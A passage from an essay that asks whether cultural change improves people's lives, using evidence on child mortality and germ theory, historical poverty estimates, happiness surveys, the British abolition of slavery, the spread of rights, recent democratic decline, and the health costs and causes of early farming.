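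The best evidence about the role of knowledge comes from doctors' children. Preston and Michael Haines found that in the United States around 1900 these children died at a rate only about 6 per cent below the average, although their parents had more money than most and knew as much medicine as anyone. By 1924 the rate was about 35 per cent below the average. Doctors still had very few drugs that worked against infections, but they had learned that germs cause disease, and they could boil milk, wash their hands and keep a sick child away from the others.

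So much of the increase in lifespan came from cultural change in the sense used here. Germ theory is a belief and hand-washing is a practice, and both spread by copying. Even the part that came from higher incomes may have had cultural causes, if new ideas set off modern economic growth.

The evidence on doctors' children also supports the view that people choose what serves them, at least once they can tell what works. Parents in 1850 surely wanted their children to survive as much as parents in 1924 did, but could not tell that milk or dirty hands had killed a child. The choice view predicts this kind of late improvement where benefits are hard to observe.

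However, knowledge was not enough by itself, because a household cannot build a sewer and may not be able to boil its water. NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition* describes Werner Troesken's finding that bacteria in city water were more closely linked to deaths among Black Americans than among white Americans. One possible reason is that Black families could not afford to make the water safe at home, so they depended on whoever controlled the waterworks.

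Those people sometimes had selfish reasons to act. In the German Empire, where political power was very unequal, the economic elite supported spending on water and sewers because their factories needed clean water and healthy workers. Like the landowner who drained the marsh, they acted as the dependence view predicts. The extra years of life among people over 65, like pensions, are harder to explain on that view.

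### How poor people used to be

Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) popularised a chart in which about 90 per cent of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in the early nineteenth century. Extreme poverty here means living on less than $1.90 a day at 2011 American prices, too little to cover food and other basic needs. The World Bank now uses $3 a day at 2021 prices. On that measure, the rate fell from 47 per cent in 1981 to around 10 per cent today, according to The Conversation's *Has Extreme Poverty Really Plunged Since the 1980s?* (2025), which disputes the method.

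From 1981, the chart uses surveys that ask households what they earn or consume. Its earlier figures come from estimates of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, object that historical GDP leaves out much of what poor people provided for themselves by farming, gathering and grazing animals. If a landlord fences off a forest and sells the timber, GDP goes up, even though the villagers have lost their firewood. In India, GDP per head rose by 27 per cent between 1870 and 1921, while famines killed tens of millions and life expectancy fell by a fifth.

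The alternative is to calculate the cost of basic needs. Researchers use local prices to find the cheapest diet that supplies enough calories, protein and fat, then add a little for clothing, fuel and housing. For periods without household surveys, they compare this cost with the wages of unskilled labourers. The result is a welfare ratio, where 1 means one labourer can just support a family of four.

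A labourer's estimated welfare ratio, his yearly income divided by the cost of his family's basic needs, depends heavily on how many days he is assumed to work. In an invented example, a labourer earns 8 pence a day, and basic needs cost 400 pence a year for each of the four people in his family, or 1,600 pence in total. If he works 250 days, he earns 2,000 pence, so the ratio is 1.25 and the family gets by. If he can find only 180 days of work, the ratio is 0.9 and the family goes short. Historians usually assume 250 days because they rarely know the real number.

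Sullivan and Hickel collected such wages for five regions, along with men's heights and records of deaths and famines. In most places and periods, unskilled labourers earned enough to keep a family above the line. In eighteenth-century Mexico they earned more than twice what they needed, but wages had fallen by about 70 per cent by 1810. Sullivan and Hickel conclude that extreme poverty resulted mostly from famine, war and dispossession, and was never the normal state of 90 per cent of humanity. They also argue that the rise of capitalism, which they date to around 1500, made people poorer. On their account, lasting improvement began in the 1880s in north-western Europe and in the mid-twentieth century elsewhere. They connect it with trade unions, anti-colonial movements and public services, though they say the causes need more research.

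They acknowledge that wage data come mostly from large institutions such as monasteries and trading companies, that height data often come from soldiers and prisoners, and that different researchers priced different baskets of goods. *Wage Systems and Inequalities in Global History* adds that wage studies rely too much on unskilled men paid by the day in towns. *Family standards of living over the long run, England 1280-1850* accounts for women's and children's work and for changes in the number of days worked. It still finds that a family lived just above subsistence before the Black Death, was better off afterwards, and was worse off again under the Tudors.

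The most thorough reply is *Re-examining extreme poverty before and after the transition to capitalism, 1300s–1900s* (2024). It agrees that the evidence doesn't support the 90 per cent figure, and says there is too little data for even a rough world estimate before the nineteenth century. But it rejects the claim that capitalism caused a decline. European wages were high in the fifteenth century because the Black Death had killed so many workers, and they fell as the population recovered, so any account that starts from that peak will find a decline. Wages held up best in London, Antwerp and Amsterdam, where capitalism was most advanced by the article's definition, which requires sustained economic growth.

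Japan is a useful comparison because it was largely closed to the West until 1853. Unskilled labourers there earned less than a family needed from 1741 to 1865, and their wages began to rise only as the country industrialised. In the Aztec Empire just before the Spanish conquest, about half the population fell below the line and another 43 per cent were right on it. The other European evidence is also less damning than Sullivan and Hickel suggest. They compare the heights of Europeans born in the 1850s with those of people in sixteenth-century Germany and Poland, the only two countries with such early data, but another series puts the average European man at 169 to 171 centimetres from the twelfth century to the eighteenth. Famines disappeared first from England and the Netherlands.

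The objections about Japan and the Black Death seem right, and they seriously weaken the case that capitalism made people poor in general. India is an exception, since even the critical article accepts that living standards there were better before colonial rule. But much of this dispute is about what counts as capitalism, and the claim that culture serves people doesn't depend on the answer. Both sides agree that ordinary workers in most of Europe were no better off in 1800 than in 1500. If culture tends to improve people's lives, it did very little for their wages during those three centuries.

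The Black Death also provides some of the best evidence that wages depended on workers' bargaining power. Wages rose across Europe after the plague, even where peasant revolts failed, because employers had to compete for the surviving workers. In London, wages rose before serfdom had ended. Most of the gain disappeared once workers were plentiful again.

The two leading estimates of past poverty rates are far apart. Allen (2020), in *Poverty and the Labor Market*, finds that about a quarter of the English were extremely poor in the late Middle Ages and fewer than 10 per cent by 1688. He puts the rate in northern India at about a quarter in the early nineteenth century and blames the much higher rates of 1980 on the colonial era. Moatsos, in *Global extreme poverty*, also measures poverty by the cost of basic needs, but gets 80 per cent for the United Kingdom in 1820 and 65 per cent for India.

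Allen uses tables compiled at the time that show how many people belonged to each social class and what they earned. Moatsos mostly works backwards from modern incomes using national income growth, which brings back the problem with GDP. His poverty line for nineteenth-century Britain is also unusually high, at nearly $5 a day, and he gives his 1820 figures for every region the lowest of four quality grades. Allen's figure is more credible for England, where the records are good, but his figure for India rests on surveys of one region. Nobody has comparable records for most of the world.

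Moatsos's series is more useful for the recent past. In it, the world rate of extreme poverty falls from 76 per cent in 1820 to 10 per cent in 2018, mostly after 1950. About 760 million people were extremely poor at both dates, but the number who were not grew from about 240 million to nearly 7 billion.

Even here, China alone can change the overall result. Between 1990 and 2005, extreme poverty in China fell from 66 to 19 per cent on the World Bank's old measure. Measured against the official price of basic needs, it rose from almost nothing in 1990 to 68 per cent in 1995, then fell to 24 per cent in 2005. Sullivan and Hickel think the end of socialist provision made food less affordable. Moatsos doubts that people could always buy goods at the official prices, so the 1990 figure may be too low. LSE's *New research on global poverty* (2024) notes that good data on basic needs generally cover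 only 1980 to 2008, which leaves out the years when Moatsos thinks China made much of its progress.

Measuring children's heights avoids the argument about prices. Gallardo-Albarrán and Moatsos report that the share of children who are very short for their age fell dramatically during the twentieth century, in rich and poor countries alike. European men born in the 1980s averaged 177 centimetres. Together with longer lives, this makes it very hard to doubt that most people today are better fed and healthier than people were in 1900. We cannot be as confident that people in 1800 were better fed and healthier than people in 1500.

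### Whether people became happier

Surveys of happiness typically ask people to rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, or to say whether they are very happy, fairly happy or not very happy. Richer people give higher ratings than poorer people in the same country, and people in richer countries give higher ratings than people in poorer ones. Across countries, each doubling of income goes with about the same rise in satisfaction, so an extra thousand dollars makes much more difference in Kenya than in Norway.

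In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that Americans had become much richer since 1946 but did not report being happier. He suggested that people judge their incomes by comparison with others, so nobody becomes happier when everyone's income rises together.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that satisfaction had usually risen with income over time, though the United States remained an exception. Changes in survey questions had made Japan look like a clear case of growth without greater happiness, but satisfaction there rose during the periods when the wording stayed the same. Also in 2008, Inglehart and colleagues reported that happiness had risen since 1981 in 45 of the 52 countries with a long enough record. They attributed much of this rise to people's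 growing sense of freedom to choose how to live.

Easterlin replied that such studies fail to separate recoveries from long-run growth. Suppose a country's income rises by 30 per cent and its average satisfaction by 0.3 points in every boom, and they fall by 10 per cent and 0.3 points in every slump. After five booms and five slumps, people are more than twice as rich but no more satisfied than at the start. Anyone who studied a single boom would conclude that growth makes people happy. When Easterlin and his colleagues looked only at changes over ten years or more, they found no reliable link between growth and satisfaction. In China, income per head grew at least fourfold between 1990 and 2010, while satisfaction fell for about a decade and then recovered, ending no higher than it began.

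Life satisfaction in China fell when many state workers lost their jobs and the benefits that went with them, so the fall may reflect insecurity more than income. Neither side can easily account for changes in people's standards. A person who rates her life at 7 today may have a higher standard for a 7 than her grandmother did, in which case flat answers could hide a real improvement. On balance, growth probably makes people in poor countries more satisfied, but it is much less clear that it still does so in rich ones.

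The evidence on happiness is the weakest part of the evidence for progress in welfare, and it covers less than a century. But even if people are no happier in an average year than they used to be, they live about twice as long as people did in 1900, and far fewer parents lose a child.

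## Abolition and the spread of rights

Parents boil their children's milk to protect their own families, but the end of slavery is much harder to explain by self-interest. Enslaved Africans had no vote in the parliaments that freed them, and many people who did have a vote profited from slavery. Abolition is therefore a good test of whether moral concern can defeat self-interest. Britain offers the best evidence that it can, but historians disagree about whether slavery was still profitable, why Britons turned against it, and how safe it was to continue.

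### How slavery ended

Between 1500 and 1870, ships took about 12.5 million people from Africa in the Atlantic slave trade, according to Uniflection's *The World the Atlantic Made*. About 10.7 million survived the crossing, so roughly one in seven died on the way.

Slavery was normal for most of recorded history. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told 80,000 Hours that earlier critics challenged particular practices or the enslavement of particular groups, such as fellow Christians or fellow Muslims, but nobody had organised to end slavery everywhere. In the 1680s some Quakers in North America began to argue that slaveholding conflicted with their pacifism and simple living. They had no clergy who could silence them, but the Quakers did not expel members who owned slaves until the 1760s and 1770s. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker in Pennsylvania, then sent pamphlets throughout the colonies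 and England arguing that nobody should own slaves. In 1787 campaigners in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1791–1804 | Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue revolt and found Haiti |
| 1792 | Denmark decrees an end to its slave trade from 1803 |
| 1794 | France abolishes slavery in its colonies, but Napoleon restores it in 1802 |
| 1807 | The United States and Britain ban the slave trade |
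| 1833 | Britain passes a law to free enslaved people in most of its empire |
| 1848 | France abolishes slavery for good |
| 1865 | The United States abolishes slavery after the Civil War |
| 1888 | Brazil becomes the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery |
| 1942 | Ethiopia abolishes slavery |
| 1962 | Saudi Arabia and Yemen abolish slavery |
| 1980 | Mauritania abolishes slavery, but makes owning people a crime only in 2007 |

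Similar laws could have very different causes. Congress banned the slave trade three weeks before the House of Commons did, but Morgan's *Ending the Slave Trade* (2010) describes how little the American ban cost its potential opponents. The United States played a minor part in the trade, and most Southern planters were happy to see imports stop. Planters who already owned enough people could even gain, since a ban would raise slave prices. The American law of 1807 is therefore poor evidence of moral concern.

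### Whether slavery still paid

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery for economic reasons. In his account, the West Indian plantations were becoming less profitable, and the industrialists whom slavery had helped make rich no longer needed it.

Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, replied that Britain abolished its slave trade when slavery was at the height of its potential, and damaged its own economy by doing so. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* gives figures that support him. Just before abolition, British ships carried 52 per cent of the captives crossing the Atlantic and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar, and both shares were rising. Most of the decline that Williams described came after abolition. Over the next 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by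 nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

A few historians still defend Williams on this point, including Selwyn Carrington and David Ryden, according to Drescher (2011) in *Antislavery Debates*. A review in The New York Review of Books suggests that the dispute has lasted partly because a colony can make good profits while its society is unbalanced and impoverished, and people in Britain may have judged slavery by old colonies such as Barbados instead of the rich new ones. But Brown knows of no case in the Americas where slaveholders gave up slavery because it no longer paid. If slavery had been dying out because it was unprofitable, we would expect some of them to have done so.

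Another economic explanation has held up better. Industry may have given power to people who had little to lose from abolition, even though slavery was still profitable for others. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, tested this with about 12,000 petitions that British towns sent to Parliament against slavery or the slave trade between 1788 and 1833. Industrial towns may also have differed from other places in other ways, so they followed the same parishes over time. As coal use grew across England, petitioning increased more in parishes with coal underground. They found a similar pattern in places with fifteenth-century water mills, which were early sites of industry.

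Figueroa and Fouka also found that in the parliamentary votes of 1833, members with industrial interests were more likely to favour low compensation for slave owners and better terms for the people being freed. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to plantations, compared with 30 per cent of members with merchant interests. But money does not explain all the votes. Only 7 per cent of titled members had such links, yet they were, if anything, less favourable to abolition than merchants. Industrialists also spoke more about harm and fairness than other members, even when the subject was not slavery. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that both interests and values mattered, which seems right, since it was much easier for a cotton manufacturer to oppose slavery in Jamaica than to stop buying cotton from the American South.

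### Why Britons turned against it

Most educated Britons already thought slavery was wrong by the middle of the eighteenth century, but they did nothing about it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown compares them to people today who know the case against eating meat and eat it anyway. Brown identifies the American Revolution as the turning point. Colonists who demanded liberty blamed British merchants for bringing slaves to America, and their British opponents blamed the colonists for owning them. Neither side meant to free anyone. But once each side had blamed the other for slavery, opposing it became a way for people, and later for Britain as a whole, to show their virtue.

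Opposing slavery also required little sacrifice from most Britons, since few of them owned slaves and they could do it by signing a petition. Where slavery was central to the economy, the same beliefs had much less effect. Many Quakers lived in Barbados, a major sugar colony, but those who objected to slavery there had little success.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that abolition cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867 and led to about 5,000 British deaths, mostly from disease. The philosopher William MacAskill describes the 1.8 per cent as the cost of enforcing abolition, which is misleading because the navy, courts and diplomacy accounted for only 0.05 per cent of national income a year. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up, such as selling captives, supplying slave traders and exporting goods to the West Indies. That part of the estimate is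 much less certain, because it depends on how British trade would have grown without abolition.

Some Britons knew that opposing slavery would cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, although they expected to lose exports to Africa. From 1835 to 1846, British consumers paid at least £5 million a year extra for sugar because import duties protected sugar grown by free workers. Parliament then equalised the duties, so there was a limit to what Britons would pay. But it kept the naval patrols against the slave trade. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by Gwee and Tan of the votes on ending the patrols, which found that support for them was mainly ideological.

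Sympathy for Africans was only part of that ideology. The movement's core was Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as one of several connected evils for which God would punish the country. The three largest of these groups made up only about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807, but they and their allies sometimes held the balance of power between the main parties. Kaufmann and Pape therefore give more credit to domestic religion and political luck than to a belief in universal human equality. The case is still evidence that moral beliefs can override material interests, but it is weaker evidence that people will make large sacrifices simply out of sympathy for strangers.

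### What enslaved people did

In Saint-Domingue, the richest slave colony in the Americas, enslaved people freed themselves by force. Public Books' *How Haiti Destroyed Slavery and Led the Way to Freedom* notes that Haiti declared slavery a crime against humanity in 1807, when Britain stopped only its trade in slaves. Haiti fits the view that people win rights through leverage, since the colony's wealth depended on enslaved workers and they were able to withdraw their labour and obedience.

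It is less clear how much revolts explain abolition elsewhere. *The Haitian Revolution, 1791-1804* treats Haiti as one of the main causes of the later emancipation laws. The historian Nelly Schmidt goes further, arguing that a revolt hastened every emancipation decree in the British, French, Spanish, Danish and Dutch colonies. Marques replies in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery* that most Western countries passed their laws without a recent revolt, and that slaves had rebelled since antiquity without ending slavery as an institution.

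Marques is right that revolts alone were not enough, but they could matter more once a political movement existed to use them. In Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831, some rebel leaders tried to limit violence, and Drescher notes that their restraint strengthened the abolitionists in Britain. The Jamaican revolt also helped persuade members of Parliament that slavery endangered the colonies. So Britain could not have kept exploiting enslaved people in complete safety. But planters had put down revolts for generations, and slavery lasted in Brazil for 84 years after Haiti became independent, so fear cannot be the whole explanation either.

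The 1833 law also depended on political change in Britain. The Reform Act of 1832 had given more men the vote and weakened the planters' allies in Parliament. Even then, Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual spending, and made most of the freed people keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

### Whether abolition might not have happened

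In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill asks whether abolition was more or less bound to happen, like the spread of electricity once people understood it, or whether history could easily have gone another way, as it could have with neckties, which also spread almost everywhere. He thinks abolition may have been like neckties, and that slavery could have remained legal and widespread to this day.

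MacAskill relies heavily on Brown's book *Moral Capital*, which calls the British abolition movement a historical accident. He also cites Michael Taylor, who thinks emancipation might have stalled if Parliament had not passed it by 1838, because leading campaigners were dying. Wyman-McCarthy writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) that nearly all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill credits changes in moral belief and neglects revolution, war and the payments to slave owners. The criticism is fair, but abolition looks even less inevitable given that it took a civil war in the United States.

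However, "not inevitable" can mean anything from very unlikely to almost certain. Brown thinks the unlikely step was the start of an organised movement, and that some law against slavery became far more likely once campaigners were raising the issue in every generation. His view therefore gives more support to the claim that abolition could have been long delayed than to the claim that it might never have happened.

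Those who think abolition would have come anyway point to industry and liberal ideas. The historian David Eltis argues that once people believed in equal rights and freedom from coercion, they moved toward abolition to be consistent. The movement could also have started in other ways. French thinkers such as Montesquieu and Condorcet denounced slavery, evangelical preachers quarrelled with planters who would not let slaves hear the gospel, and Brown thinks Massachusetts might have banned slavery even without the Revolution.

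But liberal societies have long tolerated large inconsistencies. The amendment that abolished American slavery made an exception for the punishment of crime, and from 1901 Mississippi ran a profitable prison farm where guards made convicts pick cotton under threat of whipping. Industrial societies also found uses for forced labour, and Nazi Germany had about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War. Machines would not have made slavery useless, because enslaved people have also worked as servants, craftsmen, soldiers and officials, and owners have very often kept them for sex.

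The best way to settle the question would be to find societies that turned against slavery independently. Haiti abolished slavery without British example or force, and Denmark's decree against the slave trade came fifteen years before the British ban, so Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery without British example or force is too strong. But Haiti, Denmark and Britain belonged to one Atlantic world and shared many of the same ideas, so they are not independent tests. In China, rulers repeatedly restricted slavery and it repeatedly returned, until the final abolition in 1909, which counts against a steady tendency toward freedom. The petitions that Figueroa and Fouka studied cannot settle the question either, because industrial towns were joining an existing campaign.

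Abolition no longer seems to depend on British power. Britain lost its empire, and no country has made slavery legal again. However much luck helped it begin, the norm now seems to sustain itself.

### Forced labour today

Slavery still exists, though illegally. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated in 2022 that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021 and another 22 million were in forced marriages. People sometimes add these figures and conclude that more people are enslaved now than the whole Atlantic slave trade carried.

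That comparison is misleading. The Atlantic figure counts everyone shipped over nearly four centuries, while the modern one counts people who meet its definition at one moment. The definitions also differ. Forced labour means work done against a person's will under threat of a penalty, so it includes a migrant whose employer has taken her passport and a prisoner unlawfully compelled to work by the state. In chattel slavery, the law treated a person as property, an owner could sell her children, and courts helped him recover her if she ran away. A count for 1800 using the modern definition would have to include many serfs, debt labourers and unwilling wives, and nobody has the records to make one.

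World population has also grown about eightfold since 1800, and the 27.6 million people in forced labour were about one in 290 of the world's population. This number is terrible, but it does not show that abolition failed. Most of these people can at least appeal to a law that is supposed to protect them, even where officials ignore it.

### Rights for women and gay people

Women gained legal rights later than men in most places. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, but Switzerland did not let them vote in national elections until 1971. In England, a husband controlled most of his wife's property until Parliament changed the law in the late nineteenth century. French wives needed their husbands' permission to take a job until 1965.

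Laws on homosexuality changed even less evenly. Revolutionary France dropped its law against sodomy in 1791, England and Wales legalised private sex between men in 1967, and India did so in 2018. More than sixty countries still criminalise gay sex. Opinion can change much faster than this history suggests. Figueroa and Fouka cite American surveys in which approval of sex between adults of the same sex rose from 20 per cent in 1990 to 60 per cent in 2020.

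The arguments for reform were available long before the reforms. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* gives the example of Jeremy Bentham, who wrote essays against punishing sodomy but never published them. He also left women out of his proposal to extend the vote because he feared ridicule. The essay gives technology more credit than philosophy, and suggests that the contraceptive pill helped to start the sexual revolution, which made gay rights easier to win. Bentham's case fits well with the mixed view defended in a reply, that economic conditions limit what people can achieve but ideas affect what they do within those limits.

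Earlier reforms also helped later ones. Brown thinks the nineteenth-century movement for women's rights grew directly out of the campaign against slavery, and that the American civil rights movement made gay rights more likely. This weakens Huemer's argument that separate cultural causes would be unlikely to push so many reforms in the same direction. If each movement borrowed arguments and methods from the one before, their shared direction is much less of a coincidence.

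### Democracy in 2025

Measures of democracy have fallen recently. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which asks thousands of experts to help rate countries. The institute's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties, the rule of law and limits on the government's power.

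| | Counting each country equally | Weighting by population |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies at the end of 2025 | 87 of 179 countries | 26 per cent of people |
| Highest average score | 0.41 in 2012 | 0.39 in 2003 |
| Fall since then | 10 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Year with a similar level | 1995 | 1978 |

The two counts differ because several very populous countries have become less democratic. The share of people living in autocracies rose from 50 per cent in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025, and India alone, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, accounts for most of that rise. The population figures are better for judging how people live, but the country figures are more useful for asking whether societies tend to become democratic, since they count each country as one case regardless of its population.

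Both counts show a decline that is still spreading. In 2025, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic. Freedom of expression was worsening in 44 countries, and torture increased substantially in 33. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years, although its elections had not yet become less free. Expert ratings involve judgement, so small changes in the averages mean little, but a 30 per cent fall is hard to dismiss.

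None of the main explanations of progress easily accounts for this decline. Many of the governments responsible first won power in elections, so voters sometimes chose leaders who went on to weaken their rights. Those governments still needed their citizens to work and pay taxes, so dependence did not prevent the losses. Safety did not prevent them either, since Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States are all on the list of countries becoming more autocratic. Buchanan and Powell could again blame false beliefs about danger, but that would mean rights can shrink even while life remains safe.

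## Whether farming and early states spread at people's expense

People's health may have suffered for thousands of years after they took up farming, far longer than the recent decline in democracy, which has lasted about two decades. The oldest known farming began about 11,500 years ago in south-west Asia, and almost everyone now depends on it. If culture tends to serve the people who carry it, the first farmers should have lived at least as well as the foragers before them.

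### What the skeletons show

In 1984 Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published a collection of studies that compared the skeletons of early farmers with those of earlier foragers. In *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, Wells and Stock (2020) trace the dominant view, that populations grew while health got worse, to this collection. In many places farmers were shorter than foragers. More of them also had thin bands in their tooth enamel or porous patches in their skulls, which are signs of hunger or illness in childhood. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, later research has confirmed the fall in height, with a few exceptions. Farmers ate a narrower range of foods and went hungry when a crop failed. They also lived close to one another and to their animals, so infections spread more easily.

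Height is an imperfect guide to health because it also depends on genes. The farmers who spread across Europe descended mostly from people in Anatolia, now in Turkey, and may have been short simply because their ancestors were. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of genes and health by studying both the bones and the DNA of 167 Europeans who lived between 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. They predicted each person's height from genetic variants linked to height in living Europeans, then compared the prediction with their estimate from the person's long bones.

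People from the Neolithic, the period in which farming arrived, were 3.82 centimetres shorter than expected relative to the earlier foragers. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 25. The shortfall shrank in each later period, and by the Iron Age people had made up 3.27 centimetres of it.

This result is weaker than it sounds. Only 23 of the 167 people were foragers from before the Neolithic, and the genetic prediction explains only about 8 per cent of the variation in height. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for people's overall ancestry, the gap fell to 2.82 centimetres, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in eight. They think this adjustment goes too far, because ancestry and the genes for height overlap. But an earlier study of over a thousand skeletons, by Cox and colleagues, found that Europe's last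 foragers and first farmers were about equally tall. The recovery in height is also an incomplete measure of health, since 12 of the 13 Bronze Age skeletons that could be fully checked still had at least one mark of childhood stress.

The pattern varies a good deal by region. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) describes stunted growth in central and south-eastern Europe followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. But *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) finds that height stayed stable in China and the Levant, where people domesticated plants themselves and combined farming with foraging for a long time. In some other regions people were already getting shorter before they farmed, so farming cannot have started the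 decline there. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* likewise finds that changes in the central Mediterranean began millennia before the transition and continued for millennia after it.

Biology may also explain why people became shorter and more numerous at the same time. A body has limited energy to divide among growing, having children, fighting infection and repairing itself. Wells and Stock argue that farming supplied more energy but also brought more disease, so bodies put more energy into reproduction and immune defence and less into growth. Women had children closer together, and the extra births more than made up for any extra deaths.

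If that is right, people with short skeletons did not necessarily go hungry. But this gives little support to the view that culture serves people, because a woman who had more babies, lost more of them and was ill more often could be very successful by the standard of natural selection without living any better. The skeletons make it likely that health fell in much of Europe and several other regions, though they don't show that farming harmed everyone who took it up. They show no sign of the general improvement that the tracking claim predicts.

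### Why people took up farming

Estimates of labour productivity cast doubt on the obvious explanation for farming's spread, that it produced more food for less work. In *History lesson from the first farmers*, the economist Bowles (2011) estimated how many calories people get from an hour of foraging and an hour of farming. His sources included the records of anthropologists who had accompanied Aché foragers in Paraguay, and rainfall and crop data for Native American maize farmers in Colorado. The five foraging estimates averaged 59 per cent more calories per hour than the fifteen farming ones, after allowing for time spent grinding grain and losses to rot and pests. The gap rose to 73 per cent once he also allowed for the long wait between planting and eating and the risk of relying on a few crops.

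Five foraging groups is a small sample, and modern people are a poor guide to people who lived 11,000 years ago. But some of the resulting errors probably make early farming look better than it was, since recent farmers had better seed than the first farmers and modern foragers live mostly on land that nobody else wanted. It is at least doubtful that the first farmers got more food for their work than foragers did.

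Farmers got more food from their land than foragers did. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, cite an estimate that one hectare of wheat in early Neolithic Europe could supply more than two-thirds of the calories for a family of five. Foragers used about 6,000 hectares for every five people. The higher yield per hectare helps explain how farmers became so numerous, but it gave an individual family little reason to take up farming, because land was plentiful and labour was scarce.

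Bowles and Choi think the reason had to do with property. About half a century ago, two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, planted some rice. The rest of their group harvested it and shared it with everyone, as their customs required, and the two men gave up farming. Planting is worth the trouble only if other people respect the planter's claim to the crop, and claiming food as your own among people who share everything mostly leads to quarrels.

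In their model, a population can therefore settle into either of two stable arrangements, foraging with sharing or farming with private property. To move from the first to the second, enough people have to start respecting one another's possessions at about the same time. This was most likely to happen among foragers who had already settled beside a rich fishery or hunting ground and owned houses, stores and nets. Once such people had property rules, farming could reduce disputes even if it produced no extra food, because crops and tame animals are easier to mark as one's own than wild game.

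The model explains why people invented farming independently in at most a dozen places, although foragers everywhere knew that seeds grow into plants. It also explains why Aboriginal Australians kept foraging on land that would have suited several crops. It works less well for villages of a hundred families or more, where it would take far too long for enough people to switch by chance. Bowles and Choi suggest that these villagers may have discussed and agreed on new rules. If so, the first farmers behaved much as people do in Singh's theory, choosing a custom because it solved a problem they could see.

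A group can also choose sensibly and leave everyone worse off, as Rowthorn and Seabright (2010) show in *Property Rights, Warfare and the Neolithic Transition*. Foragers under attack can disappear into the forest, but farmers who fled would lose their houses and stored grain, so they have to build walls and guard their fields. This leaves less time for growing food. Once they have armed men, they can also raid their neighbours. The invented numbers below are the amounts of food a group has left to eat, depending on what it and its neighbours do.

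| | Neighbours forage | Neighbours farm |
|---|---|---|
| Group forages | 10 | 7 |
| Group farms | 12 | 9 |

The group does better by farming whether its neighbours forage (12 instead of 10) or farm (9 instead of 7). The neighbours face the same choice, so both groups farm and end up with 9 each, although they would have had 10 each if neither had started. They could escape this prisoner's dilemma only by agreeing not to farm, and each would be tempted to break the agreement.

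In the full model, each group divides its labour among hunting, farming and warfare, which means guarding and stealing food, without deaths or destruction. In two of the examples that Rowthorn and Seabright consider realistic, better farming makes people poorer until 22 or 33 per cent of all labour goes into warfare. Only further improvements make them better off again. The archaeology fits the idea that early farmers put a lot of labour into defence. At Jericho, for instance, people without metal tools cut a ditch thirty feet deep into the rock.

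The result depends on farmed food being much easier to steal than hunted food, and in another of the paper's examples farming makes people better off throughout. The theory also requires at least a little farming to be worthwhile from the start. Bowles's figures are averages, so they don't rule this out. A small plot on the best soil may have been worthwhile even if living entirely by farming was not.

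If the model is roughly right, farming poses the same problem for the choice view as the Californian prison gangs do. Each group gains from its own decision, but its neighbours lose more than it gains, so people can end up worse off overall even if nobody is foolish or badly informed.

### Whether foragers switched or were outnumbered

These models explain how farming could have begun. Ancient DNA can help show how it spread. If European foragers learned to farm from their neighbours, later farmers there would have inherited the foragers' DNA. If farmers instead moved in and had more children than the foragers, most of the foragers' DNA would have disappeared.

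In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) simulated people who moved around a map of Europe, had children and sometimes taught foragers to farm. The researchers varied the rate of teaching until the simulated ancestry matched that of 618 people from Neolithic Europe. In the best match, only about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year, which made farming spread only about half a per cent faster. On a simpler map, when the rate was above about three in a thousand, people in most places ended up with less than half their ancestry from the early farmers. The actual share across Neolithic Europe was more than 75 per cent. Farmers and foragers also rarely had children together.

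In *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025) used radiocarbon dates to estimate how long farmers took to replace foragers in three places. In each, farmers started at about a seventh of the foragers' numbers.

| Region | Years until farmers outnumbered foragers | Years until foragers disappeared |
|---|---|---|
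| Eastern Iberia | about 175 | about 341 |
| Denmark | about 458 | about 735 |
| Kyushu, Japan | about 417 | about 523 |

A modest difference in growth is enough to produce results like these. If farmers start at a seventh of the foragers' numbers and grow one percentage point a year faster, they catch up in about 195 years, even if neither group harms the other.

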